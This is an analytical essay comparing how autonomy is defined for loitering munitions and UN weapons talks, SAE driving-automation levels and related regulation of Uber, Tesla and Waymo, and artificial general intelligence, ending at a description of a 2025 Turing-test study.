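The catalogue is part of *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), the most detailed public attempt to find out what people still decide when they use these weapons. Bode and Watts examined munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, from makers in countries including China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. For each munition, they recorded the range, sensors, warhead and development history, and what they could learn about its automated functions and its operator's role. They also wrote case studies of the civil war in Libya, the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh and roughly the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

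Manufacturers advertise most of these munitions as having a human "in the loop", with the Harpy as the main exception. The operator authorises a strike on a target the system has designated, watches through a datalink, and can call off the attack if conditions change. Bode and Watts accept that such weapons don't fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the use of force.

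They nevertheless conclude that automation appears to have reduced the quality of operators' control. When a munition can search a large area for hours, it is less certain where, when and against whom it will strike. An operator who approves a target the machine has found may know little about it beyond what the machine displays. Control over particular strikes may then be, in their words, "more nominal than meaningful". They also point to the use of loitering munitions in populated areas, and to explosive effects that can reach well beyond the target.

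The evidence for this conclusion is thinner than the catalogue's length suggests. The catalogue partly acknowledges this by describing its entries as indicative. It draws on brochures, press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts, and its compilers never used any of the weapons or saw one tested. A munition may have an automated function that no army has switched on, and the rules under which crews operate it are mostly secret. The Harpy's maker calls it "fully autonomous", but it remained unclear whether anyone had fielded it in that mode.

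Relying on manufacturers is a particular problem here because they have reasons both to overstate and to understate autonomy. A company can advertise autonomy to impress an air force and, in the same brochure, stress the human operator because it is worried about export approval or public opinion. The study found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. AI may have been rare in 2023, or companies may have advertised it without using it, or used it without saying so.

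Bode and Watts want to know whether operators' approval has become a formality, but a catalogue can record only that a munition has an approval step. Showing that approval is a formality would require knowing how long operators have to decide, what they can see, and how often they refuse, and brochures don't include this information. Their recommendation that states publish more about operators' training and control is therefore probably the most useful one in the study, whatever one thinks of the treaty they also recommend.

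### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People most often cite the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, when they say that machines have already hunted humans on their own. The claim goes back to a report by a United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which reached the Security Council in March 2021. The report described the use of Kargu-2s against retreating forces in March 2020 and credited the weapon with a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

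That phrase describes what the weapon was able to do. By itself, it doesn't establish that any munition found and attacked a person without an operator's approval that day, or that anybody died in such an attack. Establishing either would require evidence about particular strikes, such as a record of what the operator approved or a log from the munition. The weapon would have looked the same to the retreating soldiers whether or not an operator was approving its attacks.

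Sari objects that even if the Panel's account is right, it doesn't show that the Kargu-2 carried out the full process of choosing a target. In a modern army, that process includes researching candidates, checking the research and formally approving the result. He doubts that any deployed weapon can currently do all this, because such weapons lack the computing power and the connections to other intelligence.

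This objection is correct about the whole process, but it shouldn't reassure anyone much, because none of the American, ICRC or UN definitions requires a weapon to do the work of a headquarters. Sari counts the Harpy as selecting its targets, although it doesn't research them either. If a Kargu-2 in Libya searched an area, matched a person or vehicle against a stored profile and attacked without approval, it met the American definition, though the British statement of 2018 might still have excluded it. The case is undecided partly because the public record doesn't establish what happened. Better evidence from Libya would settle that, but not the disagreement between the definitions over some of the possible events.

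### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that the standard of human control can fall without anyone changing the written rules. Suppose an army buys a munition that marks a target on a screen and asks the operator to confirm it. The army and its allies treat this confirmation as adequate control. A few years later, a manufacturer offers a version that gives the operator less time, which seems like a small step to buyers comparing it with the weapon already in service. The policy still requires "a human in the loop", but the phrase now describes much less control than it once did. Bode and Watts think something like this has been happening since the 1980s, and that the precedents have gone largely unacknowledged.

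If so, people have changed how they apply the term, which is the hardest kind of definitional drift to catch. The change would resemble the experiments in which students' idea of "blue" shifted with the dots they had recently seen.

The usual reply is that the restrictions were never meant to cover these weapons, so nothing has been eroded. The United States has argued for leaving weapons with preselected targets out of the UN definition. At the group's March 2026 meeting, some delegations warned that the draft might extend to fire-and-forget and homing missiles already in service, which armed forces can use lawfully. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further, arguing that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians can limit how armed forces use autonomous weapons but can't justify a blanket ban on existing ones.

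The reply is convincing for a missile fired at one known radar, but much weaker for the Harpy, which selected and engaged targets from the start. A definition can exclude the Harpy only by adding something like the British requirement for reasoning. The reply also doesn't really answer Bode and Watts on munitions with an approval step. They agree that most of these are not clearly autonomous weapons, but argue that human control over them has become worse, which can happen even when a weapon falls outside a definition.

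Bode and Watts's argument that the standard of human control has fallen lacks a baseline. They would need to show how good that control was before, and an artillery crew firing at map coordinates in 1980 may have known less about its target than a drone operator does today. They also urge states to retain "the current standard" of direct, real-time human assessment of each strike. That is consistent with their argument if the standard still exists formally but practice has fallen below it, though the public record doesn't show how far practice has fallen. So far, the argument is little more than a good reason to ask armies for data about strike approvals.

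The dispute is also about what humans must control. Campaigners and scholars speak of "meaningful human control", or control that is more than a formality. Bode and Watts want a person to assess each strike as it happens. The standard in the UN draft of December 2025 was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft listed ways to provide it: limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and making sure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. A commander could do most of this before launch. A Harpy confined to a small area for one hour might therefore satisfy the draft even though nobody approves its strike, but it would fail Bode and Watts's standard. "Meaningful" also suggests a minimum, while "context-appropriate" allows the requirement to vary with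 the situation.

The same disagreement appears in existing law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC holds that people must complete this check before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that the duty concerns the object the weapon will hit, which nobody knows at launch, so the duty must continue after launch. If he is right, the machine must do some of the checking, which many critics of these weapons want to rule out.

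Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition but raises a similar worry. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the UN draft would not cover AI decision-support systems, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. With these systems, as with most loitering munitions, a person still orders the strike. If approving a machine's suggestion can become a formality with loitering munitions, it can with decision-support systems too, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not address that problem.

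### The UN definition and the review conference

In 2023 the parties to the CCW gave the expert group three years to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to write the contents of a possible treaty without deciding whether there would be one. The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired its 30 days of formal meetings.

The chair asked delegations, with a day and a half left in the last week of talks, not to discuss the definition yet because it might still change (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September. In the agreed wording, an autonomous weapon combines one or more weapons with technological parts "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results, without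 a human operator intervening.

The June draft used the term "functionally integrated" for components. In den Bosch said that the new phrase meant the same and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the June wording the station was not part of the weapon. But the two do operate together, and in a network of sensors, computers and launchers the combination may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, "capable of" could cover any component that might contribute to an attack. States bound by Additional Protocol I might then have to legally review equipment that nobody would ordinarily call a weapon. Sari isn't sure that anyone intended this, but an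 edit made to win agreement has widened the definition in a way that few delegations seem to have been debating.

As the definition broadened, the draft text attached fewer restrictions to it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the ICRC called the definition workable and asked states not to weaken it. It also objected that the text contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and that the chair's drafts had dropped an earlier rule restricting these weapons to military objectives by nature. A state that disliked those rules no longer had much reason to resist a broad definition. In the terms of the invented company policy, this is a changed response, because fewer restrictions now follow when a weapon counts as autonomous.

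Governments disagreed about what should follow from the report when they met the next week. In a transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted negotiations to begin from what remained. Russia welcomed the report, saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, and said each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly judged the text incomplete but a sufficient foundation for a treaty, as Austria had.

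Support for negotiating had meanwhile grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 did so a year later. Halfway through the review conference in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is the campaign's own count, and it measures support for a binding instrument in general rather than for this draft.

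The conference did not open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the talks in detail from the perspective of the side that wanted a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

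Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, responded that armed forces were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, including AI used in targeting. That is a reason to act quickly, but it does not establish how many of these weapons strike without a person's approval, which is what the definition depends on.

The UN now has an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, but the definition carries no treaty obligations. This may be part of why states with views as different as Austria's and Russia's could agree on it, since a government gives up little by accepting a broad description of weapons it remains free to use. The lack of obligations also means that the definition has not yet been tested much. If the next talks produce binding rules, every state with a Phalanx or a Harpy will have a reason to reconsider what "capable of" covers. The December 2025 draft expressly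 allowed for later changes to the definition and for the exclusion of certain types of system.

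## Autonomy in cars and the levels of driving automation

Like the weapons negotiators, engineers who classify automated cars had to describe a machine that shares its job with a person. In January 2014, SAE International, an association of engineers, published a standard called J3016. It sorts driving systems into six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, according to which parts of driving the system does and which it leaves to a person. SAE took most of the scheme from five categories that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published in 2013, and added a level for a car that can drive anywhere.

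Use of the levels is voluntary, and the current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes them as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". But regulators have written the levels into rules, so the level a company chooses for its product may also determine which rules apply.

### How a system gets its level

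SAE starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the car can handle, which may include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The *fallback* is the response when something fails or the car is about to leave that domain. Whoever performs the fallback either takes over the driving or brings the car to a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder.

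| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, when needed | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
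| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2 the system steers and brakes but will miss some events, so the driver has to watch the road constantly. At level 3 the person can stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. The person must also notice an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, because the system must always be able to stop the car safely by itself. A system that can do so only where there is a free shoulder is still level 3.

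Level 5 differs from level 4 only in the conditions in which the car must drive itself. A level 5 car must manage any road that a typically skilled driver could, but it may stop and wait in a white-out snowstorm that such a driver couldn't handle either. SAE also lets a company restrict a level 5 car to the United States for legal or business reasons.

Strictly, a level describes a feature rather than a car. One car can have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway system and a level 4 parking system, and the level in use at any moment depends on which feature is on.

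### A level records an intention

Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", as SAE International puts it, because nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows about the design, and the level shows users which part of the driving the manufacturer expects them to do. The level doesn't change when the user or the system fails to do its part. For example, a person who dozes off in a level 3 car is still expected to take over, and a level 5 system that meets one road it can't handle does not automatically drop to level 4.

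A driving system can improve enormously without changing level. Suppose the driver of a car with a level 2 system has to correct a mistake every 10 kilometres, and after some years of updates, only every 100,000 kilometres. The system is still level 2 if the manufacturer still tells drivers to supervise it.

A higher level doesn't mean a more sophisticated system. Level 4 shuttles have run at airports for decades, but they are much easier to build than a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather because little can go wrong on their enclosed courses. In 2023, California approved a level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz that worked on certain freeways at up to 40 miles per hour. By then, Tesla's level 2 system was driving customers through city streets. The Tesla did far more of the driving that people find difficult, but its driver had to watch the road and the Mercedes driver did not.

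A car's level of automation does not measure how well it drives. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) explains that Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4, and they would still be at that level if they crashed more often than human drivers. According to *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, but also that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

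I think SAE's choice is defensible, because a person sitting in a car needs to know what to do, and they can't learn that from a crash rate. But it leaves a gap for anyone who uses a level to trigger duties. A manufacturer that calls a poor system level 4 is promising something the system can't do, and a crash may expose the false claim. It can truthfully call an excellent system level 2, though, if it wants the driver to keep watching. If the duties begin at level 3, the manufacturer can avoid them for as long as it is willing to leave the responsibility with its customers.

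### What changed between 2014 and 2021

The names, numbers and basic distinctions of the levels have hardly changed since 2014, which is unusual for a capability definition. SAE revised the supporting terms instead.

| Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Six levels, with "driving mode" as the term for a system's conditions |
| September 2016 | "Operational design domain" replaces most uses of "driving mode"; clearer boundaries between levels 0, 1 and 2; a vehicle that only the system drives must be at level 4 or 5 |
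| June 2018 | New terms, corrected errors, and more explanation of concepts that readers had misunderstood |
| April 2021 | Separate definitions of remote assistance and remote driving; a sharper boundary between levels 3 and 4; a vehicle designed to run without a driver on board may now be at level 3 |

SAE International said in the 2016 revision of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* that it would "preserve" the original levels. Replacing "driving mode" was an improvement because the term left out many of the conditions that matter, such as weather. SAE International's summary of the 2018 edition describes that year's changes as mostly clarifications.

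In 2021 the committee was mainly concerned with the boundary between levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) pointed out that the simplified chart most people know stayed the same, so the public saw less of this. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, found that people learn about them through the media, so many have probably never seen the definitions behind the chart.

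A successor to the joint ISO/SAE edition of 2021 has been in preparation since 2023, when DIN, the German standards institute, opened its project for it. In September 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as current, though under review.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

In the 2021 edition, SAE International distinguishes two roles for a person who supports a car remotely when nobody is at the wheel. In *remote assistance*, the person gives the car information or advice while the system does all the driving. In *remote driving*, the person performs some of the driving task or the fallback in real time.

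Suppose a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat stops at unexpected roadworks. If a remote worker draws a new path around the cones and the car drives along it, the worker is assisting, and the car can be at level 4. If the car is designed to hand over to a remote worker who steers it through, the worker is performing the fallback, and the car is at level 3.

Occasional remote driving doesn't lower a vehicle's level unless its design relies on a person to bring it to safety. SAE gives the example of a level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself at the roadside, and is then driven back to its depot remotely. It remains level 4 because it had already reached safety unaided.

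Before 2021, this level 3 arrangement didn't fit SAE's definition of a vehicle dedicated to automated driving, which had to be at level 4 or 5. SAE then widened the definition to allow a remote person who is ready to take over, provided that this person can notice evident failures as well as respond to requests. This condition is demanding because a remote person can't feel a car pulling to one side. Still, the change makes an empty driver's seat weaker evidence of autonomy than it was before.

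### Why SAE avoids "autonomous" and "self-driving"

SAE recommends against using "autonomous" to describe driving automation. In robotics, the word had long described systems that make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people gradually came to use it to mean "automated". This broader use obscures whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. Some people use the word only for level 5 and others for every level, while some American states have defined it as roughly level 3 and above. In law, "autonomy" also means self-government, which doesn't fit driving systems because even the most advanced ones follow their users' commands.

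"Self-driving" is also ambiguous. People use it to mean that no driver is present, that nobody in the car is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of that task. In the last sense, a car with adaptive cruise control is self-driving.

SAE's preferred phrases, such as "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS means automated driving system), were never likely to catch on with the public. Its advice to avoid "autonomous" is still useful, because a legislator who puts the word in a statute has to define it, and someone will eventually test that definition.

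### The same car with the person in three places

In a hypothetical example, a company runs the same car with the same software down one San Francisco street three times. On the first trip, an attentive driver sits at the wheel. On the second, a monitor sits in the passenger seat with a button that stops the car. On the third, the car is empty and an operator watches it from an office. The software drives equally well each time.

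Where a person sits doesn't by itself determine the level of automation. SAE's definition of a remote driver includes someone inside the vehicle who can't reach the normal controls but can still operate it, such as a person in the back seat holding down a button during automated parking. A monitor who must watch for pedestrians and press the button is therefore a driver, and the system is at level 2, while a passenger who only has an emergency stop lever doesn't count as a driver.

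The legal duties below are a simplified version of California's statute and its 2018 testing rules, which the state has been revising since 2025.

| Person | What the design requires of them | Level | Duties in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at the wheel, ordinary customer | Watch the road throughout | 2 | The driver has a driver's usual duties; the company needs no testing permit |
| Driver at the wheel, testing a system meant to drive alone | Catch the prototype's mistakes | 4 | The company needs a testing permit, a trained test driver and $5 million in insurance or a bond |
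| Monitor in the passenger seat | Watch for hazards and stop the car | 2 | No driverless testing permit is available, because it requires level 4 or 5 |
| Monitor in the passenger seat, testing a system meant to drive alone | Observe, and stop the test if necessary | 4 | The company needs a driverless testing permit, a link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police |
| Remote operator | Take over when the car asks | 3 | No driverless testing permit is available |
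| Remote operator | Give advice when the car is stuck | 4 | The company needs a driverless permit, and the operator needs a driving licence |

Both test rows are at level 4 because SAE classifies a prototype by what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. SAE considers it a mistake to call such a system level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it.

The person's position does affect legal responsibility. California law treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator of an autonomous vehicle or, if that seat is empty, the person who caused the technology to engage. Moving the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat can therefore make someone else responsible, even though the car drives the same way. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

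Tesla provided a real example of the passenger-seat case in June 2025, when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with employees in that seat. An observer could not tell whether the employee was supervising a level 2 system or accompanying a level 4 system on trial, because that depends on what Tesla intended and told its staff to do.

### Uber's missing permit

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that used its own driving system, with an employee at the wheel. Uber had no testing permit, although about twenty other companies did. California's statute applied to technology with the capability to drive a car without a human's "active physical control or monitoring". Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that Uber's cars could not drive without monitoring, so they were not autonomous and, like a Tesla on Autopilot, did not need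 a permit.

Uber's reading has some basis in the wording, because the statute referred to capability and Uber's prototypes were not yet capable. But it would have exempted almost every prototype from a permit meant for prototypes, and a company would have had to apply only once it no longer needed to test. The rule's purpose is therefore a fairly clear reason to reject this reading, and SAE's principle about test vehicles supports the same conclusion.

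A week later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit, and obtained a California permit the following March. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone. A permit might not have prevented the crash, but the crash is strong evidence that defining a person's role as monitoring does not ensure that they monitor.

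### Tesla's level 2 system and its name

Tesla made a similar but stronger argument about a product on sale. In October 2020 it began letting some customers try software called "Full Self-Driving". The software could park, keep to a lane, cruise on highways and stop at red lights, but by industry standards it was driver assistance, as Fortune (2020) reported. In letters to the DMV that November and December, Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams wrote that neither this product nor Autopilot was autonomous, and that the final release of the city-streets feature would stay at level 2.

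Under SAE's scheme, that statement about the final release is decisive. Uber was developing a car to drive itself. Tesla told the regulator that it intended the finished feature to need a supervising driver, so customers needed no testing permit. But a company can express more than one intention, and a regulator who relies on design intent then has to decide which statement to believe. In January 2021, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year.

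California eventually challenged the names Tesla gave its driving systems rather than their level of automation. Tesla's website had said that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not. By the time of the decision, Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

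The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. In February 2026 the DMV dropped the dealer suspension after Tesla stopped using the term in its marketing in California. In May 2026 Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026) described the new name as more truthful.

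Customers have had less success than the regulator. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that there was no proof that all of the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. That reason leaves open whether the statement was false. One advantage of letting a regulator police names is that the DMV did not have to prove what each buyer had read.

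### "FSD" in the 2025 pay plan

Tesla has also had to define the product for a pay plan that rewards success. The plan, set out in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), could give Musk up to 423.7 million shares over ten years. Shareholders approved it in November 2025, and about 77% of the votes cast for or against were in favour. The shares come in twelve equal blocks, each requiring a certain market value and number of operational milestones. For the first block, Tesla must be worth $2 trillion and have met any one of twelve milestones.

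One milestone is an average of 10 million active "FSD" subscriptions over three months, not counting free trials. The plan defines FSD as an advanced driving system that can perform transportation tasks "that provide autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". This definition applies "regardless of the marketing name used".

This definition doesn't mention an SAE level or require that the driver be allowed to stop watching. "Or similar" widens it considerably, and "under specified driving conditions" allows any limits on where the system works. A supervised level 2 system could plausibly qualify. If so, Tesla could, without contradicting itself, tell a regulator that its software is not autonomous and also count that software towards a milestone for "autonomous or similar" systems.

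Another milestone, one million robotaxis in commercial operation, is stricter because a robotaxi must use FSD to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle". A car with a remote driver would fit that wording, but it's unclear whether a car with a monitor in the passenger seat would. The monitor might count as a driver under SAE's definitions, which the plan doesn't adopt.

The plan gives "final authority" over such questions to its administrator, which is Tesla's board or a committee of it. The administrator must act in good faith and consistently with the plan's objectives. This is better than having no rule, but the people deciding work closely with the man being paid. After September 2028, a block can also qualify without a product milestone if a law restricting FSD or robotaxis substantially harms Tesla's ability to reach one. The block then qualifies on market value alone,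 measured over a full year as well as shorter periods. A regulator that decides the system isn't good enough to drive unsupervised could therefore help remove the condition that it be in use.

### Regulating "level 2+" like level 3

Manufacturers use "level 2+" for supervised systems that do much more than hold a lane. These systems can, for example, turn at junctions and follow a route through a city. SAE does not recognise this level, and it rejects fractional levels like 2.5 because they would make it unclear who is responsible for what. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has described the lack of oversight of level 2+ systems as a level 2 loophole. One proposal for closing it is to regulate these systems like level 3 systems, and to base the requirements for permits, safety evidence and crash reporting on what a system does on the road.

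The best argument for this is about attention. A driver who covers 40 kilometres a day, in a system that errs every 10 kilometres, gets four reminders a day to watch the road. If the system improves to one error every 10,000 kilometres, the driver gets a reminder about every eight months. The system has become much better and the driver has almost certainly become worse at catching its errors, but its level of automation is the same as before.

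Opponents have a good argument against copying the level 3 rules on the driver's role to level 2+. A level 3 system has to recognise when it needs help and keep driving until the person responds. A level 2+ system might do neither, so a rule that let its driver look away would be dangerous. That is not an argument against copying the company's duties. American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems as well as higher ones since 2021, so a duty need not start at level 3.

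Setting the boundary is the harder problem. If turning at junctions makes a system level 2+, a manufacturer can avoid that classification by removing the turns or asking the driver to confirm each one. The confirmation could become as much of a formality as an operator's approval of a loitering munition's strike. A boundary based on observable behaviour still seems preferable to one based on stated intent, because an outsider can check whether a car turns at junctions.

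### The British test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving by both intention and capability. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its makers designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it is capable of doing so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it instead of a person, and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

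Under the second condition, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone in the passenger seat, or anywhere else, is watching the road in order to stop it. A car with a remote driver would fail the first condition because a person would be in control. A car with a remote assistant who only gives advice can meet both conditions.

Ministers decide whether a vehicle passes, using safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company takes responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. A person in charge while the feature drives is immune from most driving offences, but must take over when the vehicle issues a proper demand to do so. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, which would have simplified a dispute like California's.

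Unlike an SAE level, authorisation requires someone other than the manufacturer to judge how well the vehicle drives. But the Act doesn't require a company to seek authorisation for a system that it tells drivers to supervise, so a very capable level 2+ car can remain outside the scheme. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with earlier pilots of passenger services.

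### Driverless cars in late 2026

American rules have begun to allow cars that can't have an attentive driver. *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides* (Walford, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal road safety regulator granted Amazon-owned Zoox the first commercial exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi. Zoox can now charge fares in a vehicle not designed for a human driver. A company operating such a vehicle can't claim that someone at the wheel is supervising it.

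On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Walford (2026) reported in *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that the DMV called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because some of the cars had entered a stretch of Bay Area road that was closed for construction work. The ban limits where the cars can go, but they are still at level 4 because their passengers have no part in the driving.

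## Artificial general intelligence

No committee maintains the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way SAE maintains its levels of driving automation. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It caught on in the 2000s among researchers who thought their field focused too much on single tasks such as chess. They wanted machines that could do many different things, which was more than "artificial intelligence" had come to mean.

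In another respect, definitions of AGI have become less demanding. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. But robots still had trouble handling ordinary objects, and common definitions dropped the physical tasks, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. People who complain about moving goalposts rarely mention this change, though it brought AGI much closer.

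### Five definitions

In **Turing's imitation game**, from 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, by any method. Turing proposed it to replace the question of whether machines think, and accepted that a machine might fail because it thought in an unhuman way. He set no pass mark, but predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

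OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on economic results, but it leaves unclear whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of job, and whether physical work counts. The standard is high in one way, because a system that only equalled people at every job would not qualify.

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. He argued against measuring skill itself because a developer can produce it at almost any fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue. If one player masters an unfamiliar game in ten rounds and another needs ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's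 definition, even if they end up equally good. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on his idea, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

**Google DeepMind's levels**, from 2023, replace the single threshold with a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". Emerging means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, Expert corresponds to the 90th percentile and Virtuoso to the 99th. Narrow and general systems are rated separately, so a chess program can't count as superhuman AGI. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at DeepMind classed ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI. However, Scientific American points out that they didn't specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must handle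 to count as general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each ability is worth 10 points, and AGI requires all 100. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

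GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points for working memory and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A typical test of that ability is to ask the model what happened in a film the user showed it last weekend.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets strong abilities hide a missing one. GPT-5's ten scores average 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one score is zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have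 a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full set of scores. The objection is strong against treating 57% as "57% of the way to AGI", but it doesn't affect the definition itself, which requires full marks on everything.

A better objection is that most people would fail the test. Full marks require high proficiency in all ten areas, which is more than a university degree demands. The phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests a much lower standard.

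### The Turing test in 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, ran the imitation game in 2025 with two groups, undergraduates and people recruited online. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and then decided which was the person. The researchers registered their design in advance and assigned the systems at random. They prompted some of the models to behave like an introverted young person familiar with internet slang.

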